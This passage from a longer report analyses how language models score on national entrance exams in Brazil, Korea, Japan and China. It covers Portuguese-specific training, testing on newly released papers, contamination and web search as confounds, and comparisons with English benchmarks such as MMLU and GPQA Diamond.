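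The most likely explanation is that the researchers counted the questions on which a group's most common answer was correct. A group can score much higher this way than its typical member. If 40% of students choose the right option and 15% choose each of the four wrong ones, the group gets full credit for the question, although 60% of its members got it wrong.

If so, the baseline probably overstates how well an average student does in languages and human sciences, and the models' lead in those areas is larger than it appears. It is less clear whether the baseline is too high or too low in mathematics and natural sciences, where a group can get an item wrong because a wrong option was the most popular, even though many of its members answered correctly. Godoy's broad conclusion probably holds for the strongest models, which score above 94% in every area. A better baseline is needed to support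 the claim that GPT-4.1 Nano trails students in mathematics.

### DeepSeek-R1 from year to year

Averages over many exams don't show how much a model's score can change from one exam to the next. In *Cross-Cultural AI Reasoning*, Bender, Gomes and colleagues gave three successive ENEM exams to a version of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that anyone can download. Their version had 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, compared with 671 billion in the full model. They stored the parameters at low precision so that the model would run on modest hardware.

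The model answered each question ten times, and the researchers reported a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here n is the number of answers collected, c is the number correct, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If six of ten answers to a question are correct, pass@1 is 0.60 and pass@2 is 1 − 6 ÷ 45, or 0.87. Only pass@1 is comparable to ordinary accuracy, because a student gets one attempt and random guessing among five options would give a pass@5 of 67%.

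| Area (pass@1) | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human sciences | 92.2% | 99.0% | 98.8% |
| Languages | 86.7% | 89.5% | 86.2% |
| Natural sciences | 76.3% | 88.1% | 84.4% |
| Mathematics | 73.0% | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| All areas | 82.5% | 86.8% | 90.7% |

The same model took all three exams, so the rise in the bottom row, which Bender and colleagues describe as consistent improvement, must come from the questions or from how many of them were in the model's training data. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, after all three exams were public.

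Mathematics scores varied most, falling by 11 points and then rising by more than 26. It is hard to tell whether images account for any of this, because Bender and colleagues do not explain how they handled items that need one. Counts of those items also differ, with Nunes and colleagues labelling 23 of the 2022 mathematics items as needing an image and the later study of GPT-4's vision counting 12. Bad luck in individual attempts is not the main cause, because pass@5 for the 2023 mathematics paper was still only 77.6%, meaning the model would usually fail all five attempts on roughly a fifth of the questions.

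These swings are a good reason not to judge a model by one year's exam. From the 2023 exam alone, this model would appear to have a serious weakness in mathematics, but mathematics was its second-best area on the 2024 exam.

The researchers also noticed that the model often translated Portuguese questions before analysing them, without being instructed to. They suggest that this contributed to its high scores in human sciences. They did not test this by preventing the translation, and the scores may simply be due to the model's extensive knowledge of history and geography.

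### Does further training on Portuguese help?

Most large models learn mainly from English text. Maritaca AI, a Brazilian company, trains such models further on Portuguese text. Its Sabiá models provide some of the best evidence on whether a model needs more training on Portuguese to do well on Brazilian exams.

The clearest test is the first one, because it compares models of the same size before and after the extra training. Pires, Abonizio and colleagues (2023), in *Sabiá*, started from LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, in versions with 7 billion and 65 billion parameters. They trained both on a further 10.4 billion tokens of Portuguese web pages, about 1% of what the models had already processed. They filtered the pages for quality but describe no filter for country, so the text may include European Portuguese. The computing cost roughly $9,000 for the small model and $80,000 for the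 large one. These are the results for the large model on three sets of exam questions:

| Exam | Items | LLaMA 65B | Sabiá 65B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENEM 2009–2017 | 916 | 75.0% | 90.4% | 15.4 points |
| ENEM 2022 | 118 | 62.7% | 72.0% | 9.3 points |
| USP and UNICAMP | 178 | 53.9% | 57.9% | 3.9 points |

The 2022 result is the most trustworthy. The Portuguese training text ended in February 2022, nine months before the exam, so the model could not have learned the answers from it. Pires and colleagues could not rule out memorisation for the older exams, which many Brazilian websites reproduce. Memorisation might explain the larger gain on those exams, but so might the mix of questions. The older set excludes questions that require mathematical reasoning, while the 2022 set includes 22 mathematics items, and training on Portuguese web pages probably does little to improve a model's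 algebra.

The gain is 11 more correct answers on the 2022 exam and seven more on the USP and UNICAMP questions. Both gains could be several points too high or too low. Smaller models seem to benefit more, since the same training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's BLUEX score by 21 points.

The model probably gained knowledge as well as fluency. Pires and colleagues tested it on 14 Portuguese datasets, half originally in Portuguese and half translated from English. They rescaled the scores so that guessing earned 0 and a perfect result earned 100. The large model's average rose from 59.1 to 69.2 on the native datasets but only from 68.4 to 69.6 on the translated ones. Greater fluency alone should have helped on both. One translated question is about whether a post office box comes before the street address in American mail. The researchers point out that a model is unlikely to learn this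 from Brazilian web pages.

GPT-J, an older English-language model, scored 10.2 on the native datasets. Further training on Portuguese raised this to 25.0, but a version that other researchers had trained on Spanish scored only 5.8. Training on Spanish therefore brought no benefit on tests written by Brazilians, even though the two languages are very close. The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because the Spanish version had trouble producing answers in Portuguese and had to be scored by a different method.

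The extra training did little damage to the small model's English. Its rescaled average on six English tests fell from 50.1 to 49.0, though its scores rose on two of them.

### How long the advantage lasts

Extra training in Portuguese gives a model an advantage only until better general models arrive, which can happen within months of its release. Almeida and colleagues report in the Sabiá-2 paper that Sabiá 65B, which had this training, scored 65.4% on the 2023 ENEM, while a newer Llama model of about the same size, 70 billion parameters, scored 68.2% without it. On the 2023 USP and UNICAMP exams, Sabiá led by 73.3% to 66.3%. Each gap was five or six questions, so the two models were about level.

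Sabiá-2 Medium, the stronger of Maritaca's next two models, scored 76.0% on the 2023 ENEM, ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo (72.1%) but well behind GPT-4 Turbo (89.9%). Mathematics lowered its results. Across ENEM and the two university exams, it answered 33.0% of the mathematics questions correctly, compared with 55.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 77.3% for GPT-4 Turbo. Maritaca does not disclose Sabiá-2's size or training method, so these results don't isolate the effect of training on Portuguese text.

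The same is true of the company's most recent model. *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (Laitz, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) does not name the general model that the team trained further on Portuguese text and a large collection of Brazilian legal documents. They tested the result on multiple-choice questions from 13 Brazilian exams, including ENEM, the bar exam, an accounting certificate and a test for doctors who qualified abroad. The report does not give a separate score for ENEM or specify the year. It also includes results on a test of federal law, in which a model has to match passages to the laws that contain them.

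| Model | 13 exams | Federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, high effort | 95.0% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high effort | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-5.2, instant | 88.0% | 84.0% |
| Sabiá-4 | 86.6% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.1% | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.0% | 67.3% |
| Sabiá-3.1 | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 82.0% | 65.9% |

All of the exams took place after Sabiá-4's training data ended, but not necessarily after the other models' data did. The report is from February 2026, so it doesn't cover the November 2026 ENEM. Newer models have since overtaken the leaders in the table.

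Sabiá-4 is roughly level with GPT-4.1 on the exams and behind both versions of GPT-5.2, although it beats every other model by almost nine points at identifying Brazilian laws, after training on that kind of text. Specialised training seems to help most with facts that are scarce in general training data, and a broad set of exam questions covers relatively few of those. Reasoning made a bigger difference to the exam scores. GPT-5.2 scored 4.9 points higher at high effort than in its instant version, slightly more than Sabiá-4's 4.2-point improvement on Sabiá-3.1. Sabiá-4 has no reasoning mode, but Laitz and colleagues plan to add one to future versions.

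## How do models do on new papers they cannot have seen?

The strongest models now get nearly everything right even on papers written after their training ended. In November 2025 an OpenAI model answered all 46 mathematics items from that year's CSAT correctly. A year later an Anthropic model got every question right on the next CSAT's mathematics, English reading and Korean papers. The models can't have memorised these answers, though in several of the 2026 tests a model might have looked them up online. Weaker models and free chatbots still make many mistakes.

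### How contamination raises a score

Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share m of a paper, spread evenly over easy and hard items, and can solve a share p of the rest:

expected accuracy = m + (1 − m) × p

If two models have each memorised a fifth of the items, one that would otherwise score 70% scores 76%, and one that would otherwise score 40% scores 52%. The weaker model gains twice as much, so contamination narrows the gap between models as well as raising their scores.

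National exams can easily end up in training data once exam day is over. The exam board posts the questions and answer key, and teachers, newspapers and preparatory schools publish worked solutions. Training data collected from the web after that date may include several versions of each question. If the board keeps the paper secret until exam day and the developer finishes training the model before then, no copy can be in the training data. Outsiders can rely on this without inspecting the data, which most developers don't release.

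The safeguard can still fail if a developer updates a model after the exam without changing its name, or if a chatbot with web search finds the official key. Search has the same effect on the score as contamination, though it isn't contamination in the usual sense.

An early test of this kind used the mathematics exam that Hungarian students sat at the end of secondary school in May 2023. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave it to Grok-1 that autumn because the exam had come out after xAI collected its training data. Grok-1 scored 59%, compared with 68% for GPT-4 and 55% for Claude 2. Keiran Paster, then a doctoral student at the University of Toronto, released the questions as a dataset and tested more models.

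Paster compared the results with scores on GSM8K, a public set of English word problems at primary-school level. Several small open models matched or beat Grok-1 on GSM8K but did far worse on the Hungarian exam. They had probably trained on many problems like those in GSM8K and learned little that carried over. The exam's difficulty can't fully explain the gap, because all the models took the same exam. The exam questions were in English, so the results don't show how well the models handle Hungarian.

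Other studies have tested models on new exam papers in other languages. For example, Nunes and colleagues used the 2022 ENEM, and GAOKAO-Eval used the 2024 gaokao. The Korean study tested models the soonest after the exam.

### The CSAT on exam day

KICE posted the CSAT mathematics paper at 14:10 on 13 November 2025, and Pyeon and colleagues had a template ready. Answer formats and point values for each item number have stayed the same since 2022, so the annotators only had to fill in the questions, answers, topics and images. The team began testing within two hours. In one example from their logs, a model started on a problem at 15:52.

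All 24 models were released before the exam, so the exam paper can't be in their training data, whenever they are tested. Testing them quickly also reduced the other two risks, because developers had almost no time to update a model and few solutions were online. Pyeon and colleagues accessed the models through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface, and the settings they list don't include web search.

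Every model received the items as typed text without figures. Fourteen also received each item as a picture and as typed text with any figure attached. The researchers ran each version with both Korean and English instructions. The items stayed in Korean, but the English instructions required the model to translate the problem before solving it.

The study defines its scores as the share of available points earned, but the main results are evidently the share of items answered correctly. A model that missed one item would lose 2, 3 or 4 of the 152 points and score 98.7%, 98.0% or 97.4%. Many of the published scores are 97.8%, which is 45 of 46 items. The table converts the scores of eight models, all given Korean instructions, back into the number of items answered correctly.

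| Model | Developer | Typed text | Picture of item | Typed text with figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Codex | OpenAI | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 45 | 24 | 44 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 44 | 45 | 45 |
| gpt-oss-20B | OpenAI | 44 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 42 | 43 | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 37 | 33 | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 33 | 34 | 33 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 10 | 20 | 13 |

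GPT-5 Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming, also got a perfect score on one of the three versions with English instructions and missed one item on each of the others. GPT-5 itself got one perfect score, also with English instructions. The study's results table lists this score under picture input, but the discussion attributes it to typed text.

A high score didn't require a large or expensive model. The small open model gpt-oss-20B got 44 items right for about one cent, while Grok 4 got 45 right for $11.48. Llama 4 Maverick's low score on typed text looks like the result of a technical fault. With English instructions, it answered 30 items correctly from pictures but only 11 from typed text, and typing out a question seems unlikely to have made it so much harder. The fault may lie in how the provider ran the model or how the researchers' program extracted its answers.

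Leaving out the figures made little difference, because only eight items had one and Pyeon and colleagues found that the wording already contained the geometric information a model needed. ENEM mathematics depends much more on images.

Most models did worse when they had to read a whole item from a picture instead of typed text. With Korean instructions, the 14 image-capable models averaged 83.5% on typed text and 73.8% on pictures. Grok 4 got 21 fewer items right from pictures even though the mathematics was identical, so it evidently had trouble reading the page. The picture version is closer to the real exam, because students also read a printed page.

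The language of the instructions made little difference on average. Accuracy on typed text was 85.6% with English instructions and 84.3% with Korean, a gap of about half an item. Twelve models did better with English, nine with Korean, and three did equally well. The gap was larger for some models. MiniMax M2, a Chinese model, got 45 items right with English instructions and 38 with Korean, while Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, got 33 right with English and 38 with Korean.

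Pyeon and colleagues suggest that smaller models benefit more from English because their training data is less balanced between languages. The results don't consistently support this, since gpt-oss-20B did slightly better with Korean. The study also did not include models designed for Korean, which might respond differently.

### More reasoning, and where the models failed

OpenAI lets developers set how much GPT-5 reasons before it replies and, separately, how long the reply is. Pyeon and colleagues tested all 12 combinations of four reasoning levels and three reply lengths. Going from minimal to high reasoning raised the score from 38 of 46 items (82.6%) to all 46, and used four to five times as many tokens. Medium reasoning typically scored two or three percentage points below the best result, which is about one item. Reply length made almost no difference.

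This is cleaner evidence for the value of reasoning than the comparisons between models on Brazilian exams, because the model and the questions stayed the same. It also fits the claim that the paper was new to GPT-5, because a model that had memorised the answers would have gained little from extra reasoning time.

Calculus was the weakest area. On typed text with Korean instructions, the 24 models earned these average shares of the available points:

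| Area | Items | Points available | Average share earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculus | 8 | 26 | 77.7% |
| Geometry | 8 | 26 | 79.2% |
| Common questions | 22 | 74 | 83.9% |
| Probability and statistics | 8 | 26 | 84.7% |

Pyeon and colleagues attribute the result to the long symbolic calculations that calculus requires. They may be right, but the gap between calculus and probability is less than two exam points per model, about half the value of one hard question. A different set of eight calculus questions could easily have changed the order.

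Point values predicted model failures much better. Models averaged between 93% and 97% on two- and three-point items but only 71% on four-point items. They also scored 91% on multiple-choice items and 68% on items where they had to supply a number. These two patterns overlap because many of the hardest questions have no options. Models can also raise their multiple-choice scores by guessing.

Models evidently struggled with many of the questions that examiners expected students to find hard. The researchers finished their paper two weeks after the exam, before KICE had released student results, so they couldn't compare models and students question by question.

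The models varied widely in speed. Students have 100 minutes for 30 items, which the researchers scaled up to 152 minutes for 46. Twenty models finished within that time, including GPT-5 Codex, which took 72 minutes. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took 565 minutes, and its score would fall from 83% to about 13% if late answers didn't count. The study found no significant correlation between time taken and score.

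### The next CSAT

Journalists ran similar tests on the CSAT of 19 November 2026. For The Korea Times, Jung (2026), in *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, gave three chatbots the English reading items and the mathematics items for all three electives. These were the numbers of correct answers:

| Chatbot | English reading (28 items) | Mathematics (46 items) | Total (74 items) |
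|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, paid, high effort | 28 | 46 | 74 |
| Perplexity, free | 27 | 44 | 71 |
| ChatGPT, free | 28 | 32 | 60 |

ChatGPT lost more marks in mathematics from answers it marked as unconfirmed than from wrong answers. It marked 12 as unconfirmed and got only two of the other 34 wrong. An unsure student would guess, since a blank earns nothing. Perplexity left two questions unanswered because it couldn't reliably read a chart and a graph in the files. Its one wrong answer was on the area of a triangle inside a hexagonal prism, and it later said that it hadn't completed a reliable calculation.

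Claude also had trouble with the files. The formulas came through as garbled text, so by its own account it converted the pages into images and read those. It also reported running Python code on two probability questions to list every possible case and check its answers. Students can't run code in the exam, and Jung notes that the test didn't standardise tool use.

Jung does not say whether web search was on. KICE had published the answer keys, so search could have made the test much easier, and web search is Perplexity's main business. Claude didn't mention searching when it described its work, but that description isn't a log of what it did. The errors and blanks in Perplexity's and ChatGPT's answers suggest that they weren't simply copying the key, but Claude's perfect score offers no such evidence. Its result would be more convincing with search turned off, although GPT-5 Codex's perfect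 score a year earlier makes it quite believable.

Mathematics and English are also poor tests of a model's Korean. The Korean paper is more useful because it requires close reading of long passages and literature. 김 (2026), in *수능 국어 문제 AI한테 던져줬더니 단 '2분' 만에 만점 맞았다*, reports that the broadcaster JTBC gave this paper to Claude Opus 5.5 on the day of the exam. Claude answered all 56 items correctly in about two minutes, including both electives, although a student takes only one. For one item that required interpreting a character's words, Claude pointed out that the character had never accepted a confession as true.

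The free version of ChatGPT scored 76 points on the same paper, which would have earned the third of nine grades by the previous year's standard. The free version of Gemini also made mistakes. Claude was a paid version, so any difference between its results and theirs may reflect the product tier as well as the company. 김 doesn't report whether any of the chatbots could search the web.

### Japan's national test and the Tokyo exam

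Tests in Japan cover both multiple-choice questions and written answers on the universities' own exams. The AI company LifePrompt has given ChatGPT the multiple-choice Common Test, the national exam for university applicants, every year since 2024. Kyodo News' *ChatGPT earns perfect scores in 9 entrance exam subjects* reports that ChatGPT scored 97% across 15 subjects in January 2026. LifePrompt blocked access to search engines, so this is the best protected of the 2026 press-reported tests against looked-up answers.

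Bursa's *AI models outperform human candidates in Japanese university admissions* identifies the model as GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had released the month before. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.4%, compared with an estimated student average of 58.1%. The models could interpret regular shapes and graphs but lost marks on questions about world maps. ChatGPT scored lowest in Japanese, at 90%.

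The University of Tokyo's own exam is a harder test because candidates have to write out solutions and essays. The Todai Robot team set aside its goal of passing this exam. In LifePrompt's test a decade later, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored higher than every successful applicant. The totals, reported in Kyodo News' *In Japan, ChatGPT tops 2 universities' entrance exams*, include Common Test results. LifePrompt supplied the questions as images, and teachers from Kawaijuku, a large preparatory school, marked the written answers.

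| Exam | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Highest successful applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, sciences (out of 550) | 503 | 453 |
| Tokyo, humanities (out of 550) | 452 | 434 |
| Kyoto, medicine | 1,176 | 1,098 |
| Kyoto, law | 771 | 734 |

GPT-5.2 earned full marks in mathematics but only 25% in world history, which requires essays. Asia Business Daily's *AI Models Take University of Tokyo Exam... Surpass Top Human Scores* reports that markers found it had the knowledge but connected it poorly, and that it sometimes lost points for writing too much. Gemini 3 Pro earned 80% in world history, so not all leading models share this weakness. Its humanities total was also higher than GPT-5.2's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 passed every track at Tokyo and had the best mark in Japanese history.

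A multiple-choice history paper would not have revealed this problem. The problem is also some evidence that GPT-5.2 wasn't copying published model answers, although it is unclear from the reports on the university exams whether LifePrompt blocked search for those too.

### The 2026 gaokao

The broadest press test covered nearly the whole gaokao, including the essay. In *广东高考放榜，大模型“高考全科”测评* (2026), the Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报) tested eight Chinese and American models. It used the national papers for Chinese, mathematics and English and Guangdong province's papers for most other subjects. Each model got the same prompts and one attempt, with its reasoning mode at the highest setting. Two experienced teachers independently marked the essays and other written answers without knowing which model wrote them.

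Claude Opus 4.8 and Spark X2, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, tied for first on the science track with 708 points out of 750. Only Spark X2 passed 700 on the history track. Guangdong withholds the exact scores of its highest-scoring candidates, and the newspaper judged that these totals would have put both models in that group.

The teachers gave the essays between 53 and 57 marks out of 60. Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max wrote the best one, losing one mark for length and two for a weak ending. GLM-5.2 lost marks for stock examples, a lack of individual detail and a shallow argument. The teachers were marking qualities that a multiple-choice benchmark can't measure, but a four-mark range doesn't separate the models very well.

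In mathematics, the models differed mainly on the last and hardest questions. Some models skipped steps, and some used methods beyond the school syllabus. Spark X2 scored 15 out of 17 on the final problem, losing marks for university-level notation. An answer-only benchmark would have given that solution full marks.

The newspaper could not get a complete official set of papers, so it pieced the questions together by comparing several versions circulating online. It warned that they might differ from the originals. It also replaced Guangdong's geography paper with one from Shandong province. This doesn't affect the science total of 708 points, which includes physics, chemistry and biology but not geography.

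A reconstructed question can contain mistakes that were not in the exam. The technology site 智东西 tested Tencent's assistant Yuanbao on mathematics questions that people had recalled online (*从高考数学满分到AI辅助填志愿，国产大模型走到哪一步了？*, 2026). One question called a number "a" when it should have been "q". Yuanbao still scored 150 out of 150 on the paper, but another model might have lost marks because of the error.

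Web search is a bigger problem for the Guangzhou test. 羊城晚报 used the web versions of the models and doesn't say whether they could search. It published the results on 24 June, more than two weeks after the exam, when answers were easy to find online. Blind marking prevents teachers from favouring a model, but it can't show where the model got its answers. The scores are good evidence that current models can produce excellent gaokao scripts, but weaker evidence that they can do so without searching online.

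### New questions with familiar methods

Even a paper that no model has seen contains few completely new ideas. Testing models immediately after the CSAT rules out training on the actual questions, but the exam's format and syllabus stay much the same from year to year. Past papers, KICE's mock exams and commercial practice books all contain questions similar to each new one. Pyeon and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that immediate testing ensures that no model could have trained on similar problems.

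One of the recalled gaokao items that Yuanbao solved shows how this works. The question gives the numbers 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15, 17 and 19. The candidate must split them into six pairs whose sums rise by equal steps, then choose the step from 2, 4, 6 and 8. If the smallest sum is u and the step is d, the six sums add up to 6u + 15d. The twelve numbers add up to 108, so:

2u + 5d = 36

Yuanbao tried the options. Steps of 8 and 6 would make the smallest sum −2 and 3, but the smallest possible sum is 1 + 3 = 4. A step of 2 would make the smallest sum 13, which is impossible because two odd numbers have an even sum. A step of 4 works, with pairs that add up to 8, 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28.

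The numbers may never have appeared in this arrangement before, but Yuanbao solved the question by eliminating options, a standard exam technique, without finding a general method. Many students would do the same. Students also prepare with past papers, which isn't generally considered cheating. A high score on a new paper is good evidence that a model can handle next year's exam. It is weaker evidence that the model can solve problems that don't look like exam questions, or that it understands a method well enough to use it elsewhere. Researchers can test for narrower kinds of memorising by changing the questions, for example by replacing the correct option.

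### One paper is a small sample

A single sitting also provides few items. A model that answers 95% of CSAT-style mathematics items correctly in the long run would have about a 9% chance of getting all 46 right on a particular paper:

0.95⁴⁶ ≈ 0.09

With many strong models and several versions of the test, an occasional perfect score is unsurprising. GPT-5 Codex's four perfect scores are more impressive than one, but they aren't four independent results because the questions were the same each time. On typed text with Korean instructions, it beat GPT-5 by two items. If each of those two items had been equally likely to go to either model, the same model would have won both half the time.

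Claude Opus 5.5's results are stronger in this respect. It answered all 130 items correctly across three CSAT papers in 2026. A model with a long-run accuracy of 95% would do that about once in 800 attempts, but one with an accuracy of 98% would do it about once in 14. These calculations treat the items as independent and can't account for any help from web search.

Researchers have to test each model on papers that appeared after its training. The November 2025 CSAT was new to GPT-5, but a model trained in 2026 may have been trained on it and on dozens of worked solutions. Researchers therefore can't enlarge the sample by waiting for more exams and giving them all to the latest model, and comparisons between generations usually involve different questions.

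### Old papers, new papers and difficulty

Researchers can look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on exam papers from before and after its training ended, as Nunes and colleagues did with GPT-4 on ENEM. A lower score on the newer paper may mean that the model had memorised answers to the older one, or that the newer questions were harder. DeepSeek-R1's uneven ENEM mathematics scores suggest that difficulty can vary a good deal from year to year.

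The same problem affects reports of progress. Asia News Network's *ChatGPT 'passes' U. of Tokyo's entrance exam with top score* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's mark on the science mathematics paper rose from 38 to 120 out of 120 in one year, but both the model and the questions had changed. An easier paper is unlikely to explain such a large improvement, but it could easily explain a rise of a few points. LifePrompt's Common Test results for one popular set of subjects rose from 66% in 2024 to 91% in 2025 and 97% in 2026, and the last rise is small enough that easier papers could explain part of it.

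A second model can help to separate the two effects. Suppose model A finished training before either paper came out, while model B finished between them. In this invented example, only B could have memorised the older paper:

| Model | Older paper | Newer paper | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, saw neither paper | 80% | 74% | 6 points |
| B, may have seen the older paper | 90% | 79% | 11 points |

A's drop suggests that the newer paper was about six points harder. The other five points of B's drop could then be due to contamination:

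estimated contamination effect = B's drop − A's drop = 11 − 6 = 5 points

This estimate assumes that a harder paper lowers both models' scores by the same amount, which may not be true if the models have different strengths. It is also very imprecise. With 46 items per paper and accuracies near 80%, each score has a standard error of about six points. If the four scores vary independently, the estimate has a standard error of about 12 points, more than twice the effect in the example. Models often miss the same questions, which reduces the error somewhat, but a convincing result would still need many papers.

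Students' results on the old and new papers are another way to compare the papers' difficulty. If the students' average score falls as much as the model's, contamination is a less likely explanation for the model's drop. Even then, the candidates and their preparation differ from year to year, and a paper that is harder for students may not be harder for a model.

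## How hard are the exams compared with English benchmarks?

For the reasoning models of 2025, Brazil's entrance exams were about as hard as MMLU and much easier than GPQA Diamond, an English test of postgraduate science. The best models of 2026 answer nearly every question correctly on both entrance exams and GPQA Diamond. Researchers now compare those models using written professional exams, tasks that require software tools, and research-level problems.

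### Why the scores don't compare directly

A model that scores 90% on MMLU and 75% on a Brazilian exam may have found the exam harder, but the tests also differ in other ways. Guessing earns 25% on MMLU, which has four options per question, and 20% on ENEM, which has five. A simple correction sets the guessing score to zero on both:

adjusted score = (accuracy − guessing rate) ÷ (1 − guessing rate)

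After adjusting for random guessing, an accuracy of 60% becomes 47% on a four-option test and 50% on a five-option test. At 95% accuracy, the adjusted scores differ by less than half a point, so the number of options matters mainly for weak models.

How hard an exam is compared with an English benchmark depends largely on subject and level. ENEM covers only school subjects, and a quarter of its items are mathematics, while MMLU also includes professional subjects such as law. MMLU's questions have been public since 2020, so a model is more likely to have trained on them than on a recent exam.

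Testing methods differ too. Scores are sensitive to the prompt, according to the documentation for *simple-evals*, a library that OpenAI used to test its models. They can also depend on how the answer is extracted. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API*, GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond rises from about 46% to 54% when a language model, rather than a text-matching rule, finds the chosen letter in the reply.

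### The same models on both kinds of test

The fairest available comparison uses models tested on both the entrance exams and English benchmarks. The table combines Godoy's results on Alvorada-Bench, the collection of 4,515 Brazilian questions, with OpenAI's published scores on three English tests. GPQA Diamond has 198 four-option questions in biology, chemistry and physics that specialists designed to be difficult even for people with web access. AIME is a competition for strong American secondary-school mathematicians. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guesses are rarely correct.

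| Model | Alvorada-Bench | MMLU | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 94.6% | 92.9% | 82.8% | – |
| o1 | 93.1% | 91.8% | 75.7% | 74.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.0% | 90.2% | 66.3% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4o | 73.6% | 85.7% | 46.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 60.5% | 80.1% | 50.3% | 29.4% |
| Highest minus lowest | 34 points | 13 points | 37 points | 61 points |

OpenAI (2025) reports 98.4% for o3 on the 2025 AIME, but the model could run Python code, and OpenAI advises against comparing that score with results obtained without tools. The GPQA scores seem reliable, because GPT-4.1 scored 67% and Nano 49% in an independent test quoted in *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade*, both close to OpenAI's figures.

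The Brazilian exams appear to separate these models almost as well as GPQA Diamond does, but part of that spread comes from how Godoy ran the test. His prompts left models without built-in reasoning no room to work through a question, whereas *simple-evals* emphasises prompts that let them reason step by step. Splitting OpenAI's models into two groups shows how much this might matter. Eleven of them have scores on all three multiple-choice tests:

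| Average score | Alvorada-Bench | MMLU | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six reasoning models | 90.1% | 89.4% | 74.1% |
| Five other models | 69.1% | 85.1% | 53.6% |

The reasoning models scored no lower on the Brazilian questions than on MMLU, while the other five models scored 16 points lower. Much of that difference is probably because the other five had no room to write out their working on the Brazilian questions. Some of it may be because the Brazilian exams require more calculation than MMLU, and reasoning models are better at calculation. On GPQA Diamond, the reasoning models led by 20 points even though the other models could write out their working.

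Comparing models only within each group avoids most of this problem. Among the reasoning models, the gap between the best and worst is 13 points on the Brazilian exams, 8 on MMLU and 23 on GPQA Diamond. Among the other models, the gaps are 15, 10 and 26 points. The Brazilian exams separate similar models somewhat better than MMLU does, but only about half as well as GPQA Diamond.

The exams vary a good deal in difficulty. Godoy's 20 models averaged about 86% on ENEM and UNICAMP and 82% on FUVEST, close to the 87% that OpenAI's eleven models averaged on MMLU. The two engineering exams, ITA (68%) and IME (61%), were close to GPQA Diamond (65%). These averages cover different sets of models, but the eleven did about as well on Alvorada-Bench as all 20. The engineering exams require the most calculation, and most of the models had no room for it, so these exams probably look harder than they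 are. They are also hard for a different reason from GPQA Diamond, since an IME question can require a long chain of school algebra, while a GPQA question may depend on a fact that few people outside a specialty know.

Tests that differ in difficulty can still rank models similarly. Across the eleven OpenAI models, Alvorada-Bench has a rank correlation of 0.84 with MMLU and 0.90 with GPQA Diamond, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) found correlations above 0.7 between all pairs of five exam-style benchmarks, some in English and some in Chinese. A sixth benchmark, built from gaokao questions, correlated less strongly with the other five.

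GPT-4.1 Nano beat GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond and AIME but scored 13 points lower on the Brazilian exams and almost 6 lower on MMLU. Nano is a small model, and small models usually know fewer facts, which would hurt them more on tests that cover history, geography and literature.

### The gaokao beside the SAT

*AGIEval* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison of this kind, found a large gap between Chinese and American mathematics exams. The researchers collected 8,062 questions from the gaokao, the American SAT, law and civil-service exams, and mathematics competitions, and removed every question that needed a human marker. The table gives GPT-4's results when it reasoned step by step without solved examples, alongside their estimates for students.

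| Exam section | GPT-4 | Average student | Top 1% of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT mathematics | 95.0% | 66% | 94% |
| Gaokao mathematics, multiple choice | 50.7% | 73% | 96% |
| Gaokao mathematics, no options | 15.3% | 73% | 96% |
| SAT English | 85.9% | 66% | 94% |
| Gaokao English | 92.5% | 69% | 91% |
| Gaokao Chinese | 44.7% | 65% | 85% |
| Gaokao physics | 45.5% | 71% | 94% |
| Gaokao history | 76.5% | 64% | 85% |

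On AGIEval, GPT-4 scored 44 points higher on SAT mathematics than on the gaokao's multiple-choice mathematics. The difference in content probably matters more than the difference in language, because GPT-4 scored about the same on a set of AGIEval logic questions in the original Chinese (57.5%) and in English translation (57.8%). The SAT covers mostly algebra, data and basic geometry, while the gaokao also tests calculus and the geometry of curves such as ellipses. Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's SAT mathematics score by 30 points and its gaokao score by only 4. That might be expected if GPT-4 could work through the easier problems but often chose the wrong method on the harder ones.

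Multiple-choice options also seem to make a large difference. When GPT-4 had to supply the answer itself, its gaokao mathematics score fell to 15.3%. Some of those questions may be harder, and because the marking required an exact match, a correct answer written in another form could have been marked wrong.

The student figures can't show which exam is harder. Zhong and colleagues estimated them by dividing typical exam scores by the maximum score. The 66% for the SAT corresponds to a total of about 1,050 out of 1,600 points, but because scores start at 400, it doesn't mean that the average student answered 66% of the questions correctly. The gaokao figures presumably include the written questions that AGIEval left out.

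This comparison is now mainly of historical interest, because in 2026 Tencent's Yuanbao got full marks on a reconstructed gaokao mathematics paper. The 44-point gap between GPT-4's scores on two exams reflected its abilities in 2023 as much as the difficulty of the exams.

### Does school level predict difficulty?

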